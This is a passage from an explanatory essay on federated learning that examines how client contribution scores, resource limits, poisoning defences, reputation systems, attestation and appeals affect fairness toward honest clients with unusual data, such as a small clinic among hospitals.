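The disadvantage is that Everybody-Else also gives credit to clients that contribute nothing. If a free rider with no useful data took the clinic's place, the hospitals would together achieve 24 points. Everybody-Else would give each hospital 9 and the free rider 6, while leave-one-out and the Shapley value would give the free rider nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues deliberately give up the rule that a client contributing nothing gets nothing, in order to stop clients from directly inflating their own scores. A client could still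 try to raise its share by understating what the others add, because the total is fixed.

### How far an operator can trust a score

Disagreements as large as those in the example also occur in experiments. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with five clients that had very unequal amounts of data. They scored each client by how closely its updates resembled the aggregate and, separately, by an approximate Shapley value. Each set of scores adds up to about 1, so an equal share is 0.2.

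| Client's share of the data | Similarity score | Approximate Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 |
| 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 |
| 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 |

The similarity measure put the smallest client's contribution at a tenth of the largest client's, while the Shapley approximation put it slightly above the largest client's. The Shapley scores have margins of error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so their order means little, but they do show the clients as nearly equal. An operator who withheld the model from the lowest scorer would exclude the smallest client under the similarity measure and the largest under the Shapley approximation.

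The aggregation rule also affects the similarity score. In another test, Pejo and colleagues gave five clients similar data but replaced some of the labels with random ones, from 0% for the first client to 100% for the last, in steps of 25 percentage points. With ordinary averaging, the score ranked the clients correctly, from 0.215 for the first to 0.173 for the last. With Krum, the two clients with the most random labels scored highest, at 0.219 and 0.212, and the client with none scored lowest, at 0.188. Krum adopts a single client's update in each round, so the score then measures how closely the others resemble that client.

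The approximate Shapley value didn't follow label quality even under ordinary averaging. The client with 75% random labels had the highest score. A server operator who uses a robust rule for security and a contribution score for rewards needs to test the two together, because either can look sound when tested alone.

Clients can also manipulate these scores. In an attack that Pejo and colleagues tested on census records, a client designed its updates to raise its own score. Over several rounds, its approximate Shapley value rose by an average of 236% when clients had similar data and 39% when their data differed. Another attack lowers a chosen rival's score while keeping the damage to the model small. A clinic's low score could therefore result from a competitor's attack.

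Both attacks make the strong assumption that the attacker sees the other clients' updates before sending its own and has some of the server's test data. The attacker needed the whole test set to raise its own score, but only 1% to 3% of it to lower a rival's.

Geimer and colleagues try to make contribution scores more stable by averaging them. Their method, FedRandom, picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round and repeats the whole training process (30 times in their experiments). In 303 of 324 scenarios, the scores varied less between these runs than between eight aggregation rules used separately. This comparison somewhat favors FedRandom, because the eight rules included Krum and the five did not. Runs that mix the same five rules will also tend to produce similar scores, even if the scores are wrong.

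Geimer and colleagues checked the scores against the size of each client's dataset, which they took as the true contribution. In 85% of scenarios, FedRandom came closer to it than the average of the eight rules did. But this standard credits a clinic that has 1% of the X-rays with 1% of the contribution, whatever the X-rays show. If dataset size were the true contribution, the operator could count the examples and would not need the 30 training runs.

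The paper on von Neumann entropy uses standalone accuracy as its standard instead. Its score measures how evenly a client's update is spread across the classes the model has to recognise:

$$S = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the update, in the model's last layer, that concerns class $c$. A hospital whose update was spread evenly over eight diseases would score $\log 8$, or 2.08, and a specialist clinic whose update was split evenly between two would score $\log 2$, or 0.69. The paper argues that this approach can recognise useful updates that differ from the average, which similarity scores may penalise. That may be true of a client with varied data, but the score rises with variety within one client, so the specialist clinic gets a third of the hospital's score even if no other client has data on its two diseases.

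The combination of entropy and a similarity measure had a correlation of at least 0.95 with standalone accuracy in four of the five artificial divisions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On a handwriting dataset divided naturally among 100 clients, the correlation was only 0.40. Even a perfectly correlated measure would rank clinic C last, because its standalone accuracy is the lowest.

Pejo's experiments showed that scoring clients on something other than accuracy can change the ranking again. Those scores were nearly unrelated to accuracy scores with 20 clients, where all 16 reported correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1, but with four clients, 11 of the 16 were outside that range. On photographs divided unevenly among four clients, the correlation with accuracy was −0.32 for reliability under random noise and −0.39 for resilience to tampering, so clients that added more accuracy tended to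 make the model less robust. On film reviews, the correlations were positive. The operator of a small federation therefore can't assume that these other qualities are independent of accuracy, or that they relate to it in the same way on every task.

### Who has the resources to take part

Resources affect contributions before the server computes any score, most directly through deadlines. *FedZero* (Wiesner, Khalili and colleagues, 2024) describes how a server commonly selects about 30% more clients than it needs and aggregates as soon as enough have replied. If it needs ten updates, it asks 13 clients and discards the work of the slowest three. In one of the paper's simulations, this shortened the average round from 33.7 to 22.7 minutes. But the server will tend to discard the work of a client with a slow machine, however useful that client's data are.

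A client can miss a deadline because it has too much data. Wiesner and colleagues discard the work of any client that doesn't complete at least one pass over its data within 60 minutes. In their test on Shakespeare's text, the largest client had 27,950 examples. The slowest type of machine in the simulation processes 276 examples a minute on this task, so it would need 101 minutes for one pass over that client's data, while the fastest type would need 15. If the client with the most data had the slowest machine, its measured contribution would be zero.

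A phone that is allowed to train only while it is plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi will take part less often if its owner relies on mobile data or uses the phone for work at night. Abad and colleagues estimate that around 5% of the devices in a cross-device network are available at a time. If people with older phones or worse connections also write or speak differently from other users, the model will learn less about them, even though the server treats every eligible phone alike.

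FedZero offers a way to measure how resources affect participation. It trains models using only surplus renewable energy and spare computing capacity. Wiesner and colleagues simulated 100 clients in ten cities around the world, using real data on sunshine and computer use. The server selected ten clients per round, so with equal participation each client would take part in 10% of rounds. The researchers then gave the clients in Berlin unlimited energy and computing power and left the others as they were.

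| How the server selects clients | Berlin clients' participation, limited resources | Berlin clients' participation, unlimited resources | Best accuracy with Berlin unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from those available | 11.0% | 19.8% | 64.6% |
| Oort | 12.0% | 37.9% | 65.6% |
| FedZero | 10.2% | 11.3% | 66.9% |

Oort favours fast clients whose data the model still handles badly. If ten of the 100 clients were in Berlin, they would fill nearly four of the ten places in each round, and each of the other 90 would take part in about 7% of rounds. No client in the simulation was lazy or dishonest, but someone who saw only the participation records might conclude that Berlin's clients were more than five times as committed as the rest.

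FedZero prevents this by limiting how soon clients can return after taking part. A client that has taken part in no more rounds than average can return straight away, while one that is $k$ rounds above the average returns with probability $1/k$ in each round. Limiting Berlin's clients did not reduce the model's accuracy, and FedZero reached its target accuracy sooner than the other two methods.

These results come from simulated machines rather than phones or hospitals. Wiesner and colleagues also measured how often clients took part, but left to future work whether the model worked equally well for them.

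In hospitals, computing power may be a smaller obstacle than the paperwork and data preparation that came up in Kuo and colleagues' interviews. Nakamura adds that members of a federation must also maintain their systems and coordinate with each other throughout training. Many of these costs are nearly the same for small and large institutions. If joining cost every institution $50,000 (an invented figure), a hospital with 5,000 X-rays would pay $10 per image and a clinic with 500 would pay $100. The clinic might reasonably decide to prepare only some of its images, which would lower its contribution score further.

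### Ways to include constrained clients

An operator who wants the data of resource-constrained clients can give them less work. Wiesner and colleagues mention DISTREAL, a system that simplifies the network a client trains when the client has fewer resources available. *LEAN* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the large model fixed and has clients train small additions to it.

In LEAN, the server keeps a library of small components, each consisting of two lists of numbers. A client borrows a random selection, trains them on its own data and returns them for another client to borrow next. For a part of the model with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, one component has 2,048 numbers, while the whole part has more than a million. A client that borrows 64 components sends back an eighth as many numbers as the whole part contains, and one that borrows four sends back less than 1%.

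In LEAN, the server never averages the clients' work, so it doesn't have to wait for every client to finish. A slow phone delays only the components it has borrowed. Hu and colleagues report that LEAN beat averaging methods in most of their tests and kept working when clients' data differed so much that those methods failed. However, a client still needs enough memory and computing power to run the large model while it trains the components, so LEAN helps most when a client's main limitation is its connection.

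LEAN also makes contribution scores harder to calculate, since each component passes through many clients. A returned component directly replaces the old one, so the server has no set of simultaneous updates from which to take a median. An operator worried about sabotage would need another way to check what clients return.

Longer deadlines are simpler. In the Shakespeare example, extending the limit from 60 to 105 minutes would let the slowest type of machine finish a pass over the largest dataset. FedZero ends a round as soon as every selected client has done its minimum, so the longer limit would lengthen only rounds that included a client this slow. The delay may matter little to a federation of hospitals that trains overnight, but for a keyboard model that needs thousands of rounds, an extra 45 minutes in many of them would add weeks.

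The server can also make up for missed rounds. *CoRe-Fed* gives client $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{f_i}\right)^{\gamma} \sigma(k\rho_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part and $\rho_i$ measures how well its internal representation of the data matches the shared one. The function $\sigma$ turns a better match into a larger weight, while $\gamma$ and $k$ set the strength of the two effects. At $\gamma = 1$, a clinic that managed one round in four would get four times the weight of an equally well-matched hospital that never missed one. The server also reuses a client's last update for a while when the client is absent. However, an attacker could stay away from most rounds in order to have more influence in the others.

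Supplying hardware solves the problem when a client lacks computing power, but it can fail if the client lacks something else. In the simulation by Wiesner and colleagues, the smallest type of machine uses up to 70 watts and processes 110 photographs a minute, while the largest uses up to 700 watts and processes 742. The large machine is almost seven times as fast but uses about 48% more energy per photograph. A clinic limited by an unreliable power supply would therefore get more training done with several small machines than with one large one. If a clinic has only 500 X-rays, a faster machine won't give it more data to train on.

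Scores could also allow for capacity. A simple version would divide the amount of data a client used by the amount it could have used:

$$\text{effort}_i = \frac{\text{examples client } i \text{ trained on}}{\text{examples client } i \text{ could have trained on}}$$

A clinic that trained on all of its 500 X-rays would score 1, and a hospital that trained on 2,500 of its 5,000 would score 0.5, although the hospital supplied five times as much data. This score would be suited to judging whether a client had done its part, which is the test under the principle of fair play, but it wouldn't help the server decide how much weight to give each update. Changing only the aggregation rule doesn't have the same effect. When Pejo and colleagues used FedNova, which adjusts for how much training each client has done, the client with 6.1% of the data still had a similarity score of 0.054.

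### When clients fake incapacity

However, clients can lie about what they are able to do. The hospital that used 2,500 of its 5,000 X-rays could claim to have only 2,500, which would raise its effort score from 0.5 to 1. In the cost model described earlier, clients can also gain by exaggerating their costs.

Testing a client's machine only partly solves the problem. FedZero requires each client's training speed, which the operator can estimate from the hardware or measure with a trial run. But a trial run shows only that a client can work at least that fast, because a client that wants a lighter workload can slow its machine down on purpose.

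Operators of cross-silo federations have other evidence because they know who the clients are. A hospital's number of beds or annual scans may be public, so a large hospital would find it hard to pass itself off as a clinic with 500 X-rays. Operators can also offer to lend hardware. A client that wants to train but can't afford a computer has good reason to accept, so a refusal is some evidence of bad faith. It isn't proof, because a hospital's security rules might forbid outside equipment, or the hospital might have nobody to run it.

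The operator can also give clients less reason to lie. Nakamura gives every client equal weight in the average because a server can't easily verify how much data each one has, so a client gains no influence by overstating how much it has. The same principle applies to exemptions. A longer deadline is of little use to a client that doesn't need it, so few would lie to get one. Clients have more reason to lie for a cash payment for "full effort", so an operator who offers one should expect to spend money on checking.

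Tolerating some abuse may be worthwhile. In the example with three clients, a strict rule that excluded the clinic would produce a gain of 24 points, while a lenient rule that kept it would produce 32. If one hospital took advantage of the lenient rule and stopped contributing, the other hospital and the clinic would still reach 28. If both hospitals did so, only the clinic's 5 points would remain. The lenient rule is therefore better as long as most of the clients that can contribute keep doing so, and the operator can monitor that without first working out the motives of every low-scoring client.

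## How wrongly penalised clients can be protected

Some of the clients that an operator suspects will be honest. As explained earlier, excluding a client does more good than harm on average only if

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the client is malicious, $C$ is the loss from excluding it if it is honest, and $H$ is the harm from keeping it if it is malicious. In the calculations based on Malkani's hospital data, $C$ included only the loss to the shared model, but the answer can change a lot when $C$ also includes the excluded client's own loss.

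Suppose twelve hospitals and a clinic train a model together. In this invented example, each hospital loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy if the server excludes an honest clinic, and 5 points if it keeps a malicious one. Counting only the hospitals, $C$ is 1.2 and $H$ is 60, so the threshold is 2%. If exclusion also lowers the clinic's accuracy on its own patients by 12 points, about what clients with unusual data lost in one of the experiments below, $C$ rises to 13.2 and the threshold to 18%. If the clinic instead loses the model altogether and its accuracy falls by 40 points, the threshold is 41%. An operator who is 10% sure that the clinic is malicious should therefore exclude it if only the hospitals' losses count, and keep it in the other two cases.

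These calculations give every institution equal weight. If the operator weights by patients instead, and the clinic treats 1% of them, its 12 points raise the threshold only from 2% to 4%. The formula doesn't determine whether it is right to weight by patients, which aims at the greatest total benefit, or by institutions, which is closer to performance fairness.

### Which penalties an operator can undo

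| Penalty | What an honest client loses | How the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Part of its influence | The weight rises as the client's score improves |
| Exclusion for one round | One round's influence | Automatically |
| Timed suspension | Several rounds' influence | Automatically |
| Worse model | Accuracy for the people it serves | The operator can send the full model later, but can't undo decisions made with the worse one |
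| Permanent removal | All future influence, and usually later versions of the model | Only if the operator reverses it |

Even a very accurate detector can harm many honest clients if the penalty is permanent. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) reports that its detector misjudged fewer than 1% of honest clients on two simple image datasets. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% per round, its errors are independent, and training lasts 100 rounds. An honest client then has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never being flagged. If the server permanently removed clients at the first flag, it would lose the other 63% of honest clients, and the average honest client would miss 37 rounds. If it excluded only the flagged updates, the average would be one round.

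If the detector flags the same 1% of clients in every round, permanent removal loses only those clients, but one-round exclusions also keep them out of every round. Reversible penalties protect clients that are flagged by chance, but not a clinic whose patients remain unusual throughout training. *DROP* (2025), for example, adds up penalties over time so that the server can tell occasional false positives from persistently suspicious clients, and such a clinic would look persistently suspicious.

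Lowering a client's weight can be better than either keeping or excluding it. Near a good model, error grows roughly with the square of the distance from that model. A malicious client with a fraction $w$ of its normal weight then does harm of about $Hw^2$, and giving an honest client the same weight costs about $C(1-w)^2$. The average cost is lowest at

$$w = \frac{(1-p)C}{(1-p)C + pH}$$

With $C = 13.2$, $H = 60$ and $p = 20\%$, the best weight is 0.47, which gives an average harm of 5.6, compared with 10.6 for exclusion and 12 for full weight.

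*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the server scores each client on its performance, how unusual its updates are and its behaviour over time. Trusted clients keep their full weight, suspicious ones keep part of it, and the server excludes only the lowest-scoring group. The server keeps updating the scores, so a client with temporary network trouble can recover.

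However, recovery can be slow. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a bad round, including honest ones, and raises it slightly after each good round. If a bad round halved a client's reputation and a good one raised it by 5%, an honest client would need 15 good rounds to recover from sharing one round with an attacker. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) simulated a client that started behaving well, and it also regained its reputation only gradually, partly because clients with low reputations get few chances to improve them.

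### Matching the penalty to the evidence

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) reserves permanent removal for misconduct that anyone can prove. It is designed for federations without a central server, where small committees of clients check each other's updates. Each client first publishes a digital fingerprint of its update, which commits it to the contents without revealing them. If the client later submits something different, or an exact copy of an earlier update, the shared record proves it and the client is permanently removed. Abed and colleagues hold that no honest client can trigger these checks, though a faulty one might if it resent its last update after a crash.

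An update that merely looks unusual costs the client some reputation. The reputation $R$ starts at 0.5 and, after five warm-up rounds, changes as follows:

$$R \leftarrow 0.9R \pm 0.1$$

A client's reputation rises when the committee accepts its update and falls when the committee rejects it. A client whose reputation drops below 0.1 is suspended for five rounds and then returns with a reputation of 0.5. Further suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Three rejections in a row are enough to suspend a new client, while a client with a perfect reputation of 1 can have five in a row without being suspended.

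Abed and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue, with 16 honest clients and four malicious ones whose data differed. Across five kinds of attack, PoCQ suspended 4 of the 80 honest clients and 8 of the 20 malicious ones. Two older frameworks each excluded 12 malicious clients, but they also excluded 25 and 42 honest ones.

PoCQ missed one of the attacks completely. The malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the consensus, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, so the attackers looked more trustworthy than the honest clients. Graded suspensions wouldn't help a clinic that the committees rejected every time. In a run of 50 rounds, it would be suspended for 35 of the 45 rounds after the warm-up and have its updates rejected in the other ten.

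### Telling unusual data from sabotage

The clinic needs a test that distinguishes unusual data from an attack. In *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2020) developed one that produced more accurate models on a standard dataset than the usual detectors did.

*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) compares which parts of an image clients' models rely on. The server runs every client's model on a small set of its own images and works out which pixels mattered most to each prediction. A model trained on unusual data may be less accurate than the others but still rely on the outline of a handwritten 0. In the paper's example, malicious clients' models relied on pixels scattered over the image.

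The server adds up how similar each client's pixel maps are to every other client's, then measures how far each total falls short of the highest. It excludes clients whose shortfall is more than about three times the average, so the number excluded can vary from round to round, unlike with Multi-Krum. But if the shortfalls follow the exponential distribution that the method assumes, the server will exclude about 5% of clients even when all of them are honest.

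The main comparison is with DDaBA, an earlier defence that ranks clients by accuracy, developed by some of the same researchers. For tests in which malicious clients trained on wrong labels, the table gives the average number of honest clients with skewed data that each defence discarded per round, those clients' final accuracy, and the accuracy of the shared model.

| Dataset | Skewed-data clients discarded: DDaBA → RAB²-DEF | Their accuracy: DDaBA → RAB²-DEF | Shared model's accuracy: DDaBA → RAB²-DEF |
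|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 → 0.12 | 84.3% → 97.9% | 98.53% → 98.55% |
| Images of clothing | 1.18 → 0.23 | 76.5% → 88.4% | 88.32% → 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.03 → 0.15 | 75.9% → 88.0% | 85.03% → 85.10% |

The shared model is almost equally accurate under both defences, but clients with skewed data gain 12 to 14 points from the newer one. An operator who looked only at the shared model's accuracy would see no reason to prefer either defence and would overlook what these clients lose under the older one.

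RAB²-DEF kept more of these clients with little loss of security. On the clothing and photograph datasets, it discarded at least as many of the five attackers per round as DDaBA did. On digits, it discarded an average of 4.4, compared with 4.9 for DDaBA. When the attackers planted backdoors, it discarded more of them than DDaBA did on all three datasets and still excluded fewer clients with skewed data.

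The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. When attackers sent random weights, DDaBA discarded at most 0.31 skewed-data clients per round on average, yet these clients' accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than under RAB²-DEF. If there were five such clients, as the results suggest, discarding so few could lower their average accuracy by only about 6 points, even if the discarded clients' own models were always wrong. The average number of exclusions therefore can't explain the whole difference.

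Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call the clients they protect "poor clients", meaning clients with skewed data, not little money. The experiments don't show whether RAB²-DEF would help a clinic that misses rounds because its computer is slow. They also didn't test attacks designed to imitate honest clients' pixel maps.

### Rare data and wrong labels

Clients with wrong labels and clients with rare data both tend to have high loss, so fairness rules and filters based on loss cannot distinguish them.

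Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, separate them with a second measurement. They compare the model to a student with a low exam mark. If the student usually finds such questions hard, the low mark is unsurprising, but if the student is good at them, the answer key may be wrong. To estimate how well the model can handle client $k$'s data without relying on labels, they measure how far apart its internal representations of the different classes are:

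$$S_k = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J} n_{k,j}\,\lVert \bar{\mu}_k - \tilde{\mu}_{k,j} \rVert^2}{J-1}$$

The model sorts the client's examples into $J$ clusters, one for each class. Cluster $j$ has $n_{k,j}$ examples and centre $\tilde{\mu}_{k,j}$, and $\bar{\mu}_k$ is the centre of all the client's examples. Rare data tend to produce a high loss and a low $S_k$, because the model can't tell the classes apart. Wrong labels produce a high loss even though $S_k$ is high and the model should do well.

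The server uses both numbers to sort clients into groups with common, rare and mislabelled data. Clients in the last group either sit out the round or train only on examples that the model classifies with high confidence, using the model's labels in place of their own. The second option lets a hospital with a careless annotator keep contributing while it fixes the problem.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever kind of data the model handled worse, common or rare. When the mislabelled clients had every label wrong, the better version of FedPCA scored 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64% for FedAvg and 76% for the best competing method. On skin lesions, it scored 54%, compared with 38% for FedAvg and 48% for the best competing method.

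The "rare" data in these tests were ordinary images with added noise, which resemble the output of a bad scanner more than a rare disease. If the model confidently mistakes a clinic's rare disease cases for a common disease, the clinic will have a high loss and well-separated classes, which is the pattern FedPCA associates with wrong labels. Clients also calculate and report both numbers themselves. A malicious client could invent numbers typical of rare data, so FedPCA is better suited to honest labelling mistakes than to sabotage.

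In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) object to defences that remove a fixed number of outliers, because clients with unique data may never get to contribute. Their method tests each update on labelled examples the server holds and gives more weight to updates that improve the model, especially where it is weak. Accuracy on under-represented labels rose from 32% to 53%, and the method withstood attacks in which 80% of clients were malicious. They report that the server can need as few as ten examples per class.

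But the clinic may be the only source of examples of its rare cases. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) discusses this problem and adds a measure based on counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change a model's answer. Counterfactuals depend less on the server's examples than accuracy does.

### Mixing updates before filtering them

Other methods reduce the need to judge individual clients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes putting clients into small random groups in each round. The server averages the updates in each group, then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages. The averages differ less than the individual updates, so the rule is less likely to ignore the same clients every time.

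Suppose four hospitals send 0 for a parameter and two clinics with unusual patients send 3. The average is 1, but the median is 0, so the clinics have no influence. If the server instead groups the six clients into random pairs, averages each pair and takes the median of those averages, the clinics land in different pairs four times out of five. The three averages are then 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and their median is 1.5. When the clinics are paired together, the median is 0. Over many rounds, the median averages 1.2, close to the true average of 1.

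If five hospitals send 0 and one clinic sends 3, the bucket averages are 1.5, 0 and 0 however the clients are paired, so the median is 0. In this example, bucketing does not protect a client that is the only one of its kind, although it can protect a larger minority.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. The clients' data differed, and each bucket held two of them:

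| Rule | Accuracy without bucketing | Accuracy with bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Without bucketing, the model trained with the median learned mainly the most common digits. Centered clipping, with or without bucketing, did as well as plain averaging, and the paper recommends centered clipping for practical use.

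Bucketing takes almost no extra computation, but one malicious client can spoil its whole bucket's average. If five of 25 clients are malicious (20%), they can spoil 5 of 13 averages (38%) with buckets of two, and 5 of 9, a majority, with buckets of three. With only four hospitals, buckets of two leave the server with two averages, and it can't tell which one an attacker has spoiled. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that because clients are grouped at random, in some rounds the averages may differ as much as the original updates did, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

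In general, no defence can fully separate unusual clients from malicious ones when clients' data differ, but Karimireddy and colleagues identify an exception. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, honest updates become smaller and more alike as training continues, so an attacker's update stands out. An operator could therefore help an atypical clinic by using a bigger model, if the clinic's computers can train it.

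### Giving each client its own model

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, argue that fairness and robustness conflict largely because everyone has to share one model. Their method still trains a shared model $w^*$, but each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ by minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

The first term is the personal model's error on the client's own data. The second penalises distance from the shared model. At $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows its personal model approaches the shared one.

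Take one parameter, and suppose that the clinic's own X-rays favour a value of 3 while the shared model has 1. If the clinic's error is half the squared distance from 3, its personal model has

$$v = \frac{3 + \lambda w^*}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 2 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2.6 at $\lambda = 0.25$. If an attacker then pushes the shared value to −7, the personal value falls to −2 at $\lambda = 1$ but only to 1 at $\lambda = 0.25$. A small $\lambda$ protects the clinic from both attackers and the majority. But 3 is only what the clinic's few X-rays suggest, and with a small $\lambda$ the clinic learns less from the hospitals.

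Li and colleagues report that, across their datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust alternative, and that its accuracy varied about 10% less between clients than with the best fairness methods. Ditto requires no extra communication, but each client has to train a second model, which is a burden for a clinic with a slow computer.

Ditto reduces the harm of excluding a client's update. For example, a clinic that treats a rare disease can still adapt the shared model to its own patients, unless the operator withholds that model. Patients with the disease elsewhere don't benefit, because the shared model still never learns from the clinic's cases.

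### Proving that a client trained honestly

Remote attestation would let a client prove that it followed the training procedure, however strange its update looks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, describe a system called Sentinel that relies on a protected area of the client's processor. It works in four steps:

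1. The operator adds tracking code to the training program.
2. During training, a recorder in the protected area logs which parts of the program run and how key values such as the data, labels and model weights change.
3. The protected area signs the log together with the update and a number that the server issued for that round, so that the client can't reuse an old report.
4. The server checks the log against the expected procedure and accepts the update only if they match.

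Sentinel monitors the training program for tampering. This could catch free riders as well as attackers, and it gives an honest clinic evidence to answer an accusation. In tests with simulated clients, Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to 0%, though all the attacks tampered with the training program. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it lengthened training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%.

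Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel doesn't directly stop attacks by someone with physical access to the device. A valid log also doesn't prove that the labels were correct before training started. A hospital could mislabel its X-rays on purpose, train on them, and still produce a valid log.

Requiring attestation would shut out clients without suitable hardware, who may also be the ones that can't afford faster computers. One answer is to make attestation optional, so that a valid report clears a client but the lack of one doesn't count against it. Another is to let a client delegate its training to a better-equipped machine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such arrangements, found that the evidence for them varies widely. One design that relies on protected hardware has been tested only in simulation, and it doesn't separately guarantee that the machine completed all the work or used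 the authorised data. Another has a formal security proof and a working prototype, while a third has no way to verify the work.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

All of these methods make mistakes, so a penalised client needs a way to find out what happened and respond. RFFL, for example, removes clients permanently without showing them their reputations. A clinic that doesn't know its updates are being rejected can't look for a cause, such as a miscalibrated scanner, or defend itself.

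Several designs could supply an explanation. RAB²-DEF's pixel maps would show the clinic which parts of an image its model relies on, compared with everyone else's. If the model relied on a label in the corner of each X-ray, the clinic could crop the images and try again. In PoCQ, committee members publish the measurements behind each vote. Explanations can also show attackers how far they can go without getting caught. An operator could reduce this risk by giving detailed reasons only to the client concerned, and only after the round has ended.

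PoCQ also lets a client challenge a committee member's vote to reject its update. The member must then disclose the updates it used for comparison, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. If the published values were false, the member is permanently removed. If they were correct, the challenger loses some reputation, which discourages frivolous appeals.

This protects a clinic from a rival that votes against it dishonestly, but not an honest clinic whose update really is unusual. Repeating the calculation would confirm the result, so the clinic would lose its appeal and some reputation. It would be fairer to investigate why the update is unusual. The clinic could, for instance, provide an attestation report or let an independent radiologist check a sample of its X-rays on site. The operator could also test whether including the clinic's update improves the model for the clinic's patients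 without making it worse for others.

While an appeal is pending, the operator can leave out the suspicious updates but keep sending the clinic the full model. This protects the other members from a possible attack with little harm to the clinic's patients. If the appeal succeeds, reinstatement should undo as much of the harm as possible. PoCQ resets a returning client's reputation to 0.5, so a clinic that had earned 0.9 before a mistaken suspension would come back with less influence than it deserved. The operator should also tell the other members about the mistake if it told them about the accusation.

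PoCQ is a research design that has been tested in simulation. Hospitals and banks don't need such an elaborate system, because they know each other and, as Kuo and colleagues found, already sign contracts that cover penalties. Those contracts could require the operator to contact a client before removing it and name someone independent to hear appeals. Phones have no comparable protection. A server that can't recognise a phone from one round to the next can't notify its owner of a penalty, though it also can't carry that penalty into later rounds.

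### When the server can't see individual updates

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't single out either the clinic or an attacker. RAB²-DEF, FedVal and the detector that Ben Ghali and colleagues propose all need access to individual models, so a federation that uses secure aggregation would have to give up these defences or adapt them.

The server can still detect that a round went badly, and it may then lower the reputation of every client that took part, as in *Fast, Private, and Protected*. Suppose one of 100 clients is an attacker, and the server picks ten at random in each round. An honest client will share one in 11 of its rounds with the attacker, on average. If a bad round halves its reputation and a good one adds 5%, those 11 rounds multiply its reputation by $0.5 \times 1.05^{10}$, or about 0.81. Honest clients' reputations would therefore keep falling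 until the attacker's was so low that the server rarely selected the attacker.

Bucketing might offer a compromise. Clients could use secure aggregation within each bucket, and the server could apply a robust rule to the bucket averages without seeing individual updates. If the server rejected a bucket of two, it couldn't identify the client responsible, and both clients' updates would be lost for that round. Because the buckets change each round, evidence would build up over many rounds against a persistent attacker, but also against a clinic with unusual patients.

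Ditto needs no such compromise, because each client trains its personal model on its own machine. Attestation could in principle work alongside secure aggregation, since it checks how the client trained rather than what its update looks like. But in Sentinel the signed report covers the client's individual update, so the server would need another way to confirm that the update in the total is the one the client signed.
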